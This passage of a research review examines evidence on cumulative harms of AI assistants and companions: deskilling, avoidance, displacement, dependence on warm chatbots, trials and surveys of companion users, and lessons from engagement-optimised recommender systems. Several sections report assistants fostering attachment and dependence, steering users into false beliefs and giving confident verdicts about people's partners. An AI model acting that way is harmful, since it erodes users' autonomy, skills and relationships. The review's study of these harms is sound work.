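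People don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes, so the gap more likely reflects missed practice and less willingness to struggle. Liu and colleagues suggest that after an assistant has finished a task in seconds, working unaided feels slower and harder, which makes the next request more attractive. They also suggest that people who never work alone don't find out what they can do, which fits Hailey's loss of confidence. They tested everyone immediately, so the effect may fade by the next morning or build up over months of use.

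Newer models have surpassed the ones used in these studies, but the assistants in the coding and fractions experiments could already give complete, correct answers, so a more capable model would not restore the practice that users missed.

### Skills that fade, and skills worth losing

Unlike students who never learn something, Carl is an adult who loses what he once knew. The best-known evidence on this kind of loss comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, covering 1,443 patients. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the doctors found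 adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune that the result was a surprise and that overreliance on the AI might be part of the reason. The study was a comparison over time, not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients whom doctors examined without AI after the centres had it and earlier patients could also explain some of the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against blaming AI alone. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on work by Okumura and colleagues, describes that work as a reassuring sign that doctors who use such systems learn from them. The worry that AI can erode an established skill is reasonable,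 but so far it has one striking study behind it.

Even a proven loss of skill would not always matter. Carl can forget how to get through a recorded telephone menu, and it would be perverse for his agent to make him practise. Whether a skill is worth keeping depends on how often the person will have to manage without help, how hard the skill would be to recover, and what other abilities depend on it. Liu and colleagues point out that a calculator can do fractions, but a child who never masters them will struggle with algebra. A developer who cannot read code cannot check what an assistant has written. A doctor should stay in practice if the AI is sometimes switched off, but may lose little that patients would notice if it is always available.

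When a skill is worth keeping, the assistant can leave some of the work to the person, as the Turkish tutor did, or the person can sometimes do the whole job unaided. Both take effort, and people ask for help largely to avoid effort. A student with an upcoming exam has a reason to put up with hints, but a tired person who wants an email written may switch to another app.

### The easiest way round a hard conversation

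Suppose Ana has quarrelled with her sister. Calling her would be unpleasant, so Ana has her AI companion draft a polite message. She feels better as soon as she sends it, and that relief rewards her for avoiding the call. By the next quarrel, more has gone unsaid between them, and Ana has had less practice at difficult conversations. The same can happen when she is lonely, because the companion is free at any hour and never turns her down, whereas a friend has to be asked, may be busy and will expect her to listen in return.

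This loop differs from losing a skill because it involves other people. A developer who stops coding for a year can open the same program and start again. If Ana stops ringing her friends for a year, some of them will have stopped ringing her, and she cannot repair that by practising alone. Psychologists use the term displacement for what a person gives up for a new activity. Here, displacement makes the alternatives to the easy option worse, so the easy option becomes more attractive.

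Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *npj Digital Medicine*, propose that repeated chatbot use reinforces avoidance, which contributes to both OCD and anxiety. A paper on unsupervised chatbot use, reported by PsyPost, raises the concern that quick comfort leads people to put off seeing a professional until their condition is harder to treat. The way assistants reply may add to the problem. *When AI helps too much* (Badawi and Dolatabadi, 2026) describes a test of five language models on 1,576 real counselling conversations. As conversations grew longer, the models gave more directions and asked fewer open questions. Someone who wanted to think about whether to ring her sister might therefore leave with a plan and a finished text message. However, the test examined only the models' replies, not what users did afterwards.

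There are good reasons to doubt the direction of cause here. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Researchers raised a similar alarm about the internet, but Zaboski and colleagues recall that the group that first reported it was displacing social life later found that the effects had largely disappeared.

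Hours of use are a poor measure of displacement. Zaboski and colleagues are developing a clinical interview that rates what a person has given up: contact with people, attempting tasks alone, hobbies and exercise, and taking worries to a therapist. Someone who uses an assistant all day but has given up nothing scores zero. Hailey used ChatGPT heavily but kept her friends and still saw them often. She gave up something narrower, because she now took doubts to ChatGPT that she might have discussed with them. Carl could score high even though he asked for each new thing only once.

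To break this loop, the person has to do some of what they have been avoiding, preferably starting with something small. Carl's agent could order the heavy things and leave the bread and milk for him to fetch. Ana could work out what she wants to tell her sister with her companion's help, then make the call herself. This advice follows from how therapists treat avoidance, but no one has yet tested it in a trial with AI assistants.

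The same comfort can do good when used in that way. If Ana types out her anger one evening and rings her sister the next day in a better temper, the companion has made the call easier.

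## What studies of long-term use have found

If reassurance and convenience weaken people in the ways clinicians fear, regular chatbot users should end up lonelier, unhappier or more dependent than they would otherwise be. Researchers have looked for these changes in randomised trials, surveys in which they question the same people again months later, and records of real conversations. In the trials, a few weeks of use made little or no difference to average wellbeing. In the surveys, heavier users tend to be slightly worse off, but it is unclear how much of this is due to the chatbot.

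Most of the experimental evidence comes from four trials. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to talk to ChatGPT every day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of a model's friendship-seeking behavior toward its users (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Guingrich and Graziano (2025) compared the companion app Replika with word games (*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*). Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) followed people who had asked a chatbot for advice (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*).

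| Trial | People | Use | What the researchers varied at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | At least 5 minutes a day for 28 days | Text, neutral voice or expressive voice; free, personal or impersonal topics |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks | Warmth of the model; emotional or political topics; access to earlier chats |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | At least 10 minutes a day for 21 days | Replika or word games |
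| Luettgau and colleagues | 2,302 | One 20-minute conversation, with a follow-up after 2–3 weeks | Personal advice or a chat about hobbies; style of advice |

Only Guingrich and Graziano had a group that was given no chatbot. The other three trials can show whether one kind of chatbot use is worse than another, but not whether people would have been better off without a chatbot.

### How people feel after a month

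Kirk and colleagues made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, that differed in warmth. They adjusted the model's internal activity directly, which controlled warmth more precisely than written instructions would. The warmer versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences of their own, and showed interest in the user. The colder ones were formal and distant.

After four weeks, the two groups had the same average score for emotional health, which combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The difference was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from one another. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small, so the trial rules out even a small average effect of warmth. Social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, differed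 by 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

After a conversation with a warm version, people's mood was about 2.5 points higher on a 100-point scale than after one with a cold version, but this lift shrank as the sessions went on. The short-term lift may explain why some studies report clear benefits. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* cites research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person did. Such relief can be real without making people less lonely in the long term.

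The topic of conversation had a small effect on emotional health. After a month, people who discussed emotional matters scored 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed UK politics. To find out whether the emotional conversations had done harm or only failed to provide a benefit, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked to the model only once. The politics group did slightly better than these people and the emotional group did about the same, which suggests a missed benefit. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

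Access to earlier chats made no measurable difference to emotional or social health, although people clearly noticed when the model remembered them. This is mildly reassuring about long-term assistants, but twenty short chats give a model far less to remember than a year of regular use would.

Guingrich and Graziano also found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Their trial was much smaller, with 155 people finishing it, about 78 in each group. It had a good chance of detecting only differences of nearly half a standard deviation or more, so a moderate harm or benefit remains possible. The Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word-game players after one week and after two, but the difference had disappeared by the end of the third week.

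The same trial suggests that users' own accounts of how a chatbot affects them can be unreliable. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships, but they scored no better than anyone else on a separate questionnaire about social health. The Turkish students who overestimated how much mathematics they had learned with ChatGPT made a similar mistake.

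### Does more time do more damage?

Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier and socialised less with other people at the end of the four weeks. They also scored higher on compulsive use and on emotional dependence, which covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. These links held after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores, but they were weak. On scales with a top score of 4 or 5, the coefficients for daily time were 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socialising and 0.10 for dependence.

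The trial did not test the link between longer use and loneliness experimentally, though critics of companions might quote that result first. The researchers asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and let them continue as long as they liked. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, but one person averaged almost 28. Someone who loses a job in the second week may well talk to ChatGPT for longer and feel lonelier by the fourth, and adjusting for loneliness in the first week will not remove that effect.

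Over the month, participants as a whole became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so holidays or the season could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

The trial assigned voice and topic at random. At equal amounts of use, people who spoke to ChatGPT were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but these advantages shrank among heavy users. The expressive voice also kept people talking longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4 for text. Because voice changed how long people talked, a comparison at equal amounts of use is no longer fully random. Fang and colleagues found that personal topics left people slightly lonelier but less dependent than free conversation did. Among heavy users, dependence rose more steeply with time in the group given impersonal topics, such as how historical events shaped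 technology. Avoiding talk about feelings may therefore not be enough to prevent dependence.

Participants' initial loneliness predicted their later loneliness far better than any of these factors did. Its coefficient was 0.88, so lonely participants usually stayed lonely whichever kind of chatbot they used.

### Wanting it more, liking it less

Addiction researchers distinguish "liking", the pleasure something gives, from "wanting", the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but an addicted person may want something more and more while enjoying it less. Kirk and colleagues tested whether this happens with a friendly chatbot.

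In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had fallen to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. Yet people with a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this difference grew slightly over the month. They were also more interested in having an AI companion in the future. At the end of the study, 44% of all participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their model.

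The researchers then sorted participants by how their own ratings had changed. Liking and wanting both rose for 45% and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the model more without wanting it more. The remaining 23% wanted it more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues call a sign that dependency is forming.

That 23% may include people who weren't dependent on the model, since people can be sorry to lose something without depending on it. Sadness about endings rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model. Comparing the groups is more informative because the study was ending for everyone. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed this pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional matters, there was one more for every 11.

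The moderately warm version had the strongest effects on attachment, while the warmest put people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for the same behaviour and found that newer models tended to be warmer. The typical 2025 model was already closer to the moderately warm version than to the warmest.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this should be called addiction. Four weeks after their trial ended, Guingrich and Graziano asked participants whether they had continued with their daily task. Of the people who had played word games, 62% had continued, compared with 22% of those who had used Replika. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) says this result complicates the claim that companion use is inherently addictive. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a five-week study in which Chandra and colleagues encouraged 89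 people to use chatbots for emotional conversation. The participants became more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them, and they reported that they increasingly liked spending time with other people.

The comparison with word games is limited because the participants had not chosen Replika, and people who seek out a companion may be the most likely to form a habit. A strong habit can also be harmless, as a daily crossword is for most people, so comparing how many people continue each activity does not show which one does more harm.

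Kirk and colleagues do not claim to have found an addiction, and think the risk may be better described as displacement, with chatbot use taking time from sleep, exercise or friends. They note that in addictions, larger doses usually deepen dependence, and in severe cases people continue despite harm to their health or livelihood. In their trial, the highest level of warmth put people off, and they found no benefit and no clear harm after a month of use.

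An assistant would look for different signs depending on whether the problem is called addiction, displacement or harmful dependence. The signs of addiction are craving, loss of control and distress when access ends. With displacement, a person may use the assistant calmly for twenty minutes every evening and still be losing touch with friends. Showing harmful dependence requires evidence that people rely on the assistant and that this reliance makes them lose something they value, and no trial has yet shown both in the average user.

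### Advice that people act on

An assistant can also affect users' lives through what they do after the conversation. Luettgau and colleagues asked a representative sample of UK adults to spend 20 minutes with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a comparison group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who received personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. Even when a grading model had rated the advice high-stakes, more than 60% said they had followed it.

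Following the advice did not leave people who had discussed a problem better off than the comparison group, who had discussed hobbies. The first group's wellbeing was slightly lower just after the conversation, but the gap had disappeared by the follow-up. Within both groups, people who had followed advice felt better than those who had not, perhaps because people who are ready to make a change both take advice and improve.

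More people followed GPT-4o's advice when it had personal details about them (77.7%) than when it didn't (73.6%). The details came from a few questionnaires, and Luettgau and colleagues suspect that an assistant that remembered many conversations would have a larger effect. Reviewers judged 0.09% of the model's replies potentially harmful, and a filter had stopped these from reaching users.

This trial covered a single conversation, so it did not directly measure cumulative harm. But if three in four people act on advice after one short chat, someone who asks an assistant for advice every week could base many decisions on it over a year. Small errors in the same direction, such as a tendency to recommend avoiding difficult people, would then matter more than the safety of any one reply suggests.

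### A year of companion use

No trial has lasted long enough to test the effects of a year of chatbot use. To study those effects, researchers have to follow people who use chatbots by choice.

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over 12 months. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. When they used a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not predict feeling less connected later.

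Loneliness may lead people to use chatbots, and chatbot use may then make them lonelier. But the broader measure, which is also the more stable one, supports only the first of these effects. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and warn against strong conclusions.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. It measured how intensively people used chatbots, how far they treated them as companions, and how much they confided in them. None of the initial measurements directly predicted wellbeing a year later, but there was an indirect link through continued use. People who were heavily engaged at the start tended to remain so, and people who were heavily engaged at the follow-up had slightly lower wellbeing.

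Less time with other people accounted for much of this in their statistical model. Users one standard deviation above average in intensity spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and each additional standard deviation of in-person time was associated with about 0.15 standard deviations more wellbeing. Together, these imply a tiny loss of wellbeing, about 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers also asked about time with people only at the follow-up, so they cannot show that it had fallen. Someone who had just moved to a new city, for example, might see fewer people because of the move and talk to Character.AI to fill the time.

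Dropout makes even these small figures uncertain. Almost 63% of the original users did not return, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. Lighter users were more likely to return, as were users with lower wellbeing at the start. Zhang and colleagues corrected for the differences they had measured, but could not correct for unrecorded reasons for leaving.

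Their survey also found that people who used chatbots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship a year later, whatever their original purpose. But 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether, which suggests that many people can quit when they want to.

*Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026), by the same Stanford group, examines a single survey of 1,131 Character.AI users in more detail. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), fewer than 12% of these users gave companionship as their main reason for using the service. But just over half described their chatbot as, for example, a friend or romantic partner. Some also donated chat sessions, and more than 80% of those sessions involved emotional or social support. A developer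 who asked people what they used a companion for would therefore miss most of the emotional and social use that is relevant to this report.

Intensive use was associated with lower wellbeing among people who had few friends and relatives to confide in, especially if they wanted companionship from the chatbot. Intensive users who found their use meaningful or felt proud of it had relatively high wellbeing. An earlier version of the paper, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), reports that among people who sought companionship, those who disclosed more about themselves had lower wellbeing. Confiding in other people is usually associated with higher wellbeing.

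That contrast may be weaker evidence of harm than it seems. The disclosures included emotional distress, substance use and suicidal thoughts, and people with more of these troubles have more to disclose and lower wellbeing to start with. A survey taken at a single point in time cannot separate the effect of confiding from the effect of the troubles themselves.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026), another study of companion users, found both good and bad changes. It analysed Reddit posts by people who used companions such as Replika. After they started using companions, they wrote more about other people and expressed more grief, but they also wrote more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. In 18 interviews, users said companions made them feel understood and let them rehearse social situations, though some described relying too much on their companions and withdrawing.

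### What real conversations contain

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. Unlike surveys, this approach doesn't depend on what people remember and are willing to report. The team used a tool that classified and summarised the conversations while protecting users' privacy. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer.

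The researchers looked for three ways a conversation might leave a person less in charge of their own life. The user might come to believe something false, hand over a moral judgement to the assistant, or hand over an action that ought to express their own values, such as writing a message to end a relationship. One model first discarded irrelevant conversations, including most technical work. A stronger model then rated each risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers call what these ratings measure "disempowerment potential", because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

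Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false belief, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases together occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but in less than 1% of those on software, by far the most common subject.

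Some of the patterns resemble Ana's. In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked whether a partner loved them or whether they themselves were in the wrong, and Claude gave confident verdicts on the partner's character. In another, people sent messages that Claude had written for them and immediately regretted it because the words did not sound like their own.

More than 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, so a moderate case could still be rated severe. More importantly, Sharma and colleagues judged each conversation separately and did not follow users over time, so their rates cannot show how many people are at risk. If every user had one conversation a day for a year, a rate of 0.076% could mean that about 28% of them had one such conversation during the year, or that 0.076% of them had one every day. Cumulative harm is a much greater concern in the second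 case.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumb up or down, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when the transcript showed that a user had made a judgement or acted against their own values, which users often revealed by expressing regret. But approval remained above average when a user had adopted a false belief, probably because users who didn't know they had been misled had no reason to complain. Cases also became more common in these rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people who chose to give ratings may also have changed.

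Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, had far fewer records but looked more closely at each person. They examined 114 chat histories, excluding role-play, donated by 110 committed adult users of Replika and Character.AI. In 63.2% of the histories, they found at least one behaviour that can point to overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or deferring to the chatbot's judgement. They found evidence of harm in 12 histories (10.5%).

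These histories may not show much about slow change, because only 63 people's records had usable dates, and half of those covered a few hours at most. Harm can also be absent from the chat, since people do not always tell a companion that they have stopped answering their friends' calls.

### The people an average can hide

Some users can be harmed even when the average effect is zero. Suppose a warm chatbot lowered the emotional health of one user in twenty by half a standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged. The average would fall by 0.025 standard deviations, which is well within the interval that Kirk and colleagues found. Among a hundred million users, five million would be harmed. The same average could also include a minority who benefit.

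Luettgau and colleagues checked whether individual participants got worse. In each group, about 6–8% of people got clearly worse on a short questionnaire about depression or anxiety and crossed the threshold for possible illness. The rate was similar for people who had discussed a personal problem and people who had discussed a hobby, so the advice probably did not cause the decline. A developer with only its own users' records would see about one person in fifteen getting worse and could not tell whether its assistant had caused any of that decline.

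Trials are also least informative about the people who may be most at risk. Luettgau and colleagues chose a general sample and a single conversation partly for ethical reasons. Guingrich and Graziano found no sign that vulnerable people were affected more, but only 31 of their Replika users were in that group. Surveys have a different selection problem. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a study in which students who used GPT-3-based chatbots were much lonelier than comparable students. Simply comparing users with non-users will therefore show more loneliness among users even if the chatbot helps them.

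The most serious harm appears in individual cases. Nguyen and colleagues cite a lawsuit, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother alleges that her 14-year-old son became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona and withdrew from other activities before he died by suicide. They also cite research on users of the companion app Soulmate, some of whom reported grief, anxiety and poor sleep when it shut down.

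Lindahl (2026) reports in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are using court documents to study how people's relationships with AI companions develop, because people's chats are private. These documents can describe months of interaction in more detail than any experimental trial has. But because they come from disputes over the worst outcomes, they can show that a pattern of use may lead to serious harm, but not how many users follow that pattern or how many leave it unharmed.

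### Household agents

There is little evidence on household agents. The trials, surveys and chat records above all concern conversation, and they usually measure loneliness and mood. Those measures would miss most of what could go wrong for Ben or Carl. Ben might be cheerful while he sleeps badly and spends too much, and Carl might be less lonely but no longer able to manage the stairs.

Some of the findings may also apply to household agents. People often act on an assistant's suggestions, and do so more often when it has personal information about them, which a household agent would have a lot of. Heavy users can also become dependent on a chatbot that discusses only impersonal subjects. But an agent that does the shopping changes a person's day even if they hardly speak to it.

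A useful trial would give agents to some households immediately and to others a year later. It would track spending, sleep, physical activity and contact with other people, and occasionally test whether household members could still do the jobs they had handed over to the agents. It would need to run much longer than four weeks, because a loss like Carl's can go unnoticed for months.

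## Lessons from recommender systems about short-term approval

Nobody has yet run a year-long trial of an assistant, but people have used recommender systems every day for many years. This software chooses which posts, videos or products to show each person next. Any one choice rarely matters much, but researchers and courts have spent years asking whether thousands of them leave people better off, and companies have tried several remedies.

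### What a click can tell

A video service cannot ask viewers after every video whether it was worth their time, so it records what they click, how long they watch, and whether they like, comment or come back. The system learns from these records to predict how much each viewer would engage with each available video, and it puts the videos with the highest predictions first. What the viewer does next becomes new training data. The company tests design changes similarly, by giving a new version to a random group of users and checking whether they use the service more.

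This method works as long as people watch what they value. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) questions that assumption with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

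Kleinberg and colleagues set aside the common explanation for unsatisfying platforms, that they put profit before users, and suppose that the company wants only to make its users happy. Its platform can still leave them unsatisfied, because the company sees what people do and has to guess what they want. A well-meaning outsider who wrote a browser plug-in to reorder the feed would have the same problem.

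### Two selves on one account

In their model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share one account. The impulsive self reacts first. If a video appeals to it, which happens with probability p, the person watches another one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides. It gains an average value v from each video for as long as it still wants to be there, and after each video there is a probability q that it wants to go on. Every video also costs W, the value of whatever the person could have been doing instead. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content and q its "span". For a person who uses the service at all, the averages are:

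videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the videos the reflective self wanted and the second covers the extra ones, which bring it no value and still use up time. The reflective self foresees all this and stays away if the net value would be negative. Suppose that v is 2 and W is 1, in arbitrary units:

| Content | p | Videos wanted | Videos watched | Net value |
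|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Holds real interest for longer | 0 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| As moreish as the user will bear | 0.91 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

The company sees only the column for videos watched. Two of its changes raise that figure from 10 to 14, and it can't tell that one made the user better off and the other worse off. If it keeps making the content harder to stop watching, sessions grow to 20 videos and then the user quits altogether. This would explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

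Engagement can also be a poor measure of value when content isn't moreish. People may spend longer watching a long series of instructional videos than one good short video because they need more time to find what they came for. An assistant that takes six messages to give an answer that would fit in one would look engaging for the same reason.

Engagement data, such as how long people stay and whether they return, are still useful. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, the most engaging choice is close to the best one. In the model, the decision to visit is also better evidence of what people value than the length of the visit, because the reflective self makes that decision. But the model leaves out habit. If Ana opens her companion every night because she did so the night before, her return is weaker evidence that she values it.

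Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. That choice needs a defence, as it did when Ben's calmer view of his suppers conflicted with his midnight one. Their model also gives no estimate of how large the gap is in practice.

### An experiment on 2,000 phones

For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers used a separate random draw to assign each of two treatments.

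In the first treatment, people earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the comparison group for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of habit, since using less for a while made people use less later.

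The second treatment let people set a daily time limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and most people could not override it immediately. The limits were optional, but 78% of people set ones that constrained their use and kept them to the end. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People probably would not pay to restrict their own phone use unless they expected to use their phones more than they wanted to.

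Those 22 minutes are the direct effect. Each day's use also strengthens the habit, so Allcott and colleagues used an economic model to estimate the long-run effect of removing self-control problems entirely. Use would fall by 48 minutes a day, so they attribute 31% of it to these problems. This figure depends on the model, including its assumptions about how fast habits fade. The participants were also volunteers in the first year of the pandemic, though weighting the sample to resemble the country's population made the estimate larger.

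One result suggests that information may not be enough. Participants correctly predicted that temporarily lowering their use would reduce it afterwards. But when they learned three weeks ahead that payments were coming, they hardly cut down in advance. Their response was 12% of what the model predicts for people who take full account of habit. So Ben may order tonight even if he knows that doing so makes him more likely to order tomorrow.

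*Digital addiction*, a later policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A single limit for everyone would annoy the first group and might do little for the second.

People who used something too much were also not necessarily suffering from it. The payments raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations. The limits raised it by 0.04, which could be chance. People concentrated better and felt less distracted, but neither treatment measurably changed happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. The reductions lasted only weeks, so slower benefits remain possible. Even so, if a household agent found that Ben was ordering a third more than he would choose in advance, that would not show he was unhappy.

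### Videos that are harmless one at a time

Two video platforms, first TikTok and then another, have written rules for almost exactly the problem of cumulative harm. Tom's Guide's *TikTok just made a huge change to its For You feed* reports that The Wall Street Journal set up an automated account that behaved like a depressed user. After 36 minutes, 93% of the videos it received were about sadness or depression. In December 2021, TikTok (2021) announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting, sadness or breakups, because videos that might be fine individually could be a problem when clustered together.

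Grover and Wang, who headed product teams at TikTok, explain that the system checks the videos eligible for a person's feed for several that share a theme, such as sadness or extreme diets, and replaces some of them with videos on other topics. TikTok does not ban the theme, because experts had told the company that people who are struggling can feel more isolated if they cannot talk about it or see how others cope. They describe these limits as part of the main feed for users in general, with a separate filter that keeps mature themes from teenagers.

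YouTube's rule, introduced in autumn 2023, applies only to teenagers and pre-teens. YouTube may still recommend the videos it covers and limits only the repetition, as The Independent explains. The company chose the categories with a committee of outside experts in child development, children's media and clinical work. According to YouTube's *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and tweens*, the committee reasoned that teenagers are more likely than adults to think badly of themselves after repeatedly seeing the same idealised standards. The first three categories were videos that compare physical features and idealise some types, videos that idealise certain fitness levels or weights, and videos of intimidation or fights without contact. YouTube extended the rule to teenagers in Europe in 2024 (Euronews, 2024). An updated account, *Building content recommendations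 to meet the unique needs of teens and pre-teens*, adds bad financial advice, delinquent behaviour, and teenagers being cruel or encouraging ridicule.

YouTube doesn't say in either account how many videos count as repetition, or give any measure of whether teenagers feel better as a result. Grover and Wang report more than 15 updates to TikTok's system in a year, which measures effort rather than results. Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) reports unfavourable results from a test with French accounts that were registered as teenagers' and showed an interest in sadness or mental health. TikTok's feed led them into depressive content in less than an hour, and within three to four hours it included videos that romanticised suicide. Amnesty International campaigns on this issue, and its test didn't compare the feed with one that lacked the limits. The test shows that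 the limits failed to protect those accounts, but they may still have reduced how often such videos appeared.

These rules are attractive for an assistant because nobody has to diagnose the viewer. The experts judged the category once, and if the system wrongly breaks up a run of fitness videos for a contented young athlete, the only result is that the athlete sees a cooking video. An assistant can't make substitutions so harmlessly, because Ana would notice if her companion answered a different question from the one she asked. Lists of themes also miss patterns that nobody anticipated. A committee might well have listed nightly reassurance, but it is unlikely to have listed letting an agent do the shopping, which is how Carl's trouble began.

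### Asking, waiting and setting limits

Limits on repetition don't change the underlying signal. Companies and researchers have also tried to correct that signal by asking users what they think, rewarding results that arrive later, or letting users set their own goals.

Many platforms already run satisfaction surveys. These produce far less data than clicks do, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to check whether engagement can be trusted. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also moreish, and the company might help people stop sooner. Platforms could also estimate moreishness by asking people how much of their time they regret. Regretted time would be a flawed target, though, because it falls to zero when people never use the service. These proposals come from the model, and no trial has shown that they work. Surveys also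 depend on people knowing how they are doing, which the Turkish students did not.

Waiting for later results can correct some mistakes. A misleading headline wins a click today but loses the reader's trust, so a system that counts only the next click will favour it, while one that counts the next month's clicks may not. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* that avoiding such clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But a month of clicks still measures only use, so counting it helps when the harm eventually drives people away, and Ben's suppers do not drive him away from his agent.

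Goals that users set themselves have the best experimental support, from the limits in Allcott and colleagues' trial, but the worst record in ordinary use. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares what Meta and TikTok told European regulators about their safety tools with internal documents from US lawsuits. Screen-time tools, break reminders and parental controls often reached fewer than 2% of users under 18. Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional break reminder. TikTok's leadership at first required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%, which would have ruled out the limits in the trial, since they cut use by 16%.

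Several differences could explain the gap between 78% and 2%. The experiment enrolled adults, many of whom already wanted to cut down, and its surveys guided them in setting a limit that matched the use they had called ideal. On most phones and platforms, the tools are in a settings menu, and people can usually override a limit at once. Allcott and colleagues think simply offering the tool would have had a smaller effect, and suggest regular prompts or adjustable default limits. TikTok has done some of this. According to RTÉ, the company says it automatically sets a 60-minute limit for users aged 13 to 17 and interrupts their feed with a guided meditation after 10 p.m.

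In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission provisionally found that TikTok had not adequately assessed how features such as autoplay and infinite scroll could harm its users. Chapman and Steinberg add that the companies' European risk reports list safety measures without figures on whether they work, although internal documents show that the companies can measure this in detail.

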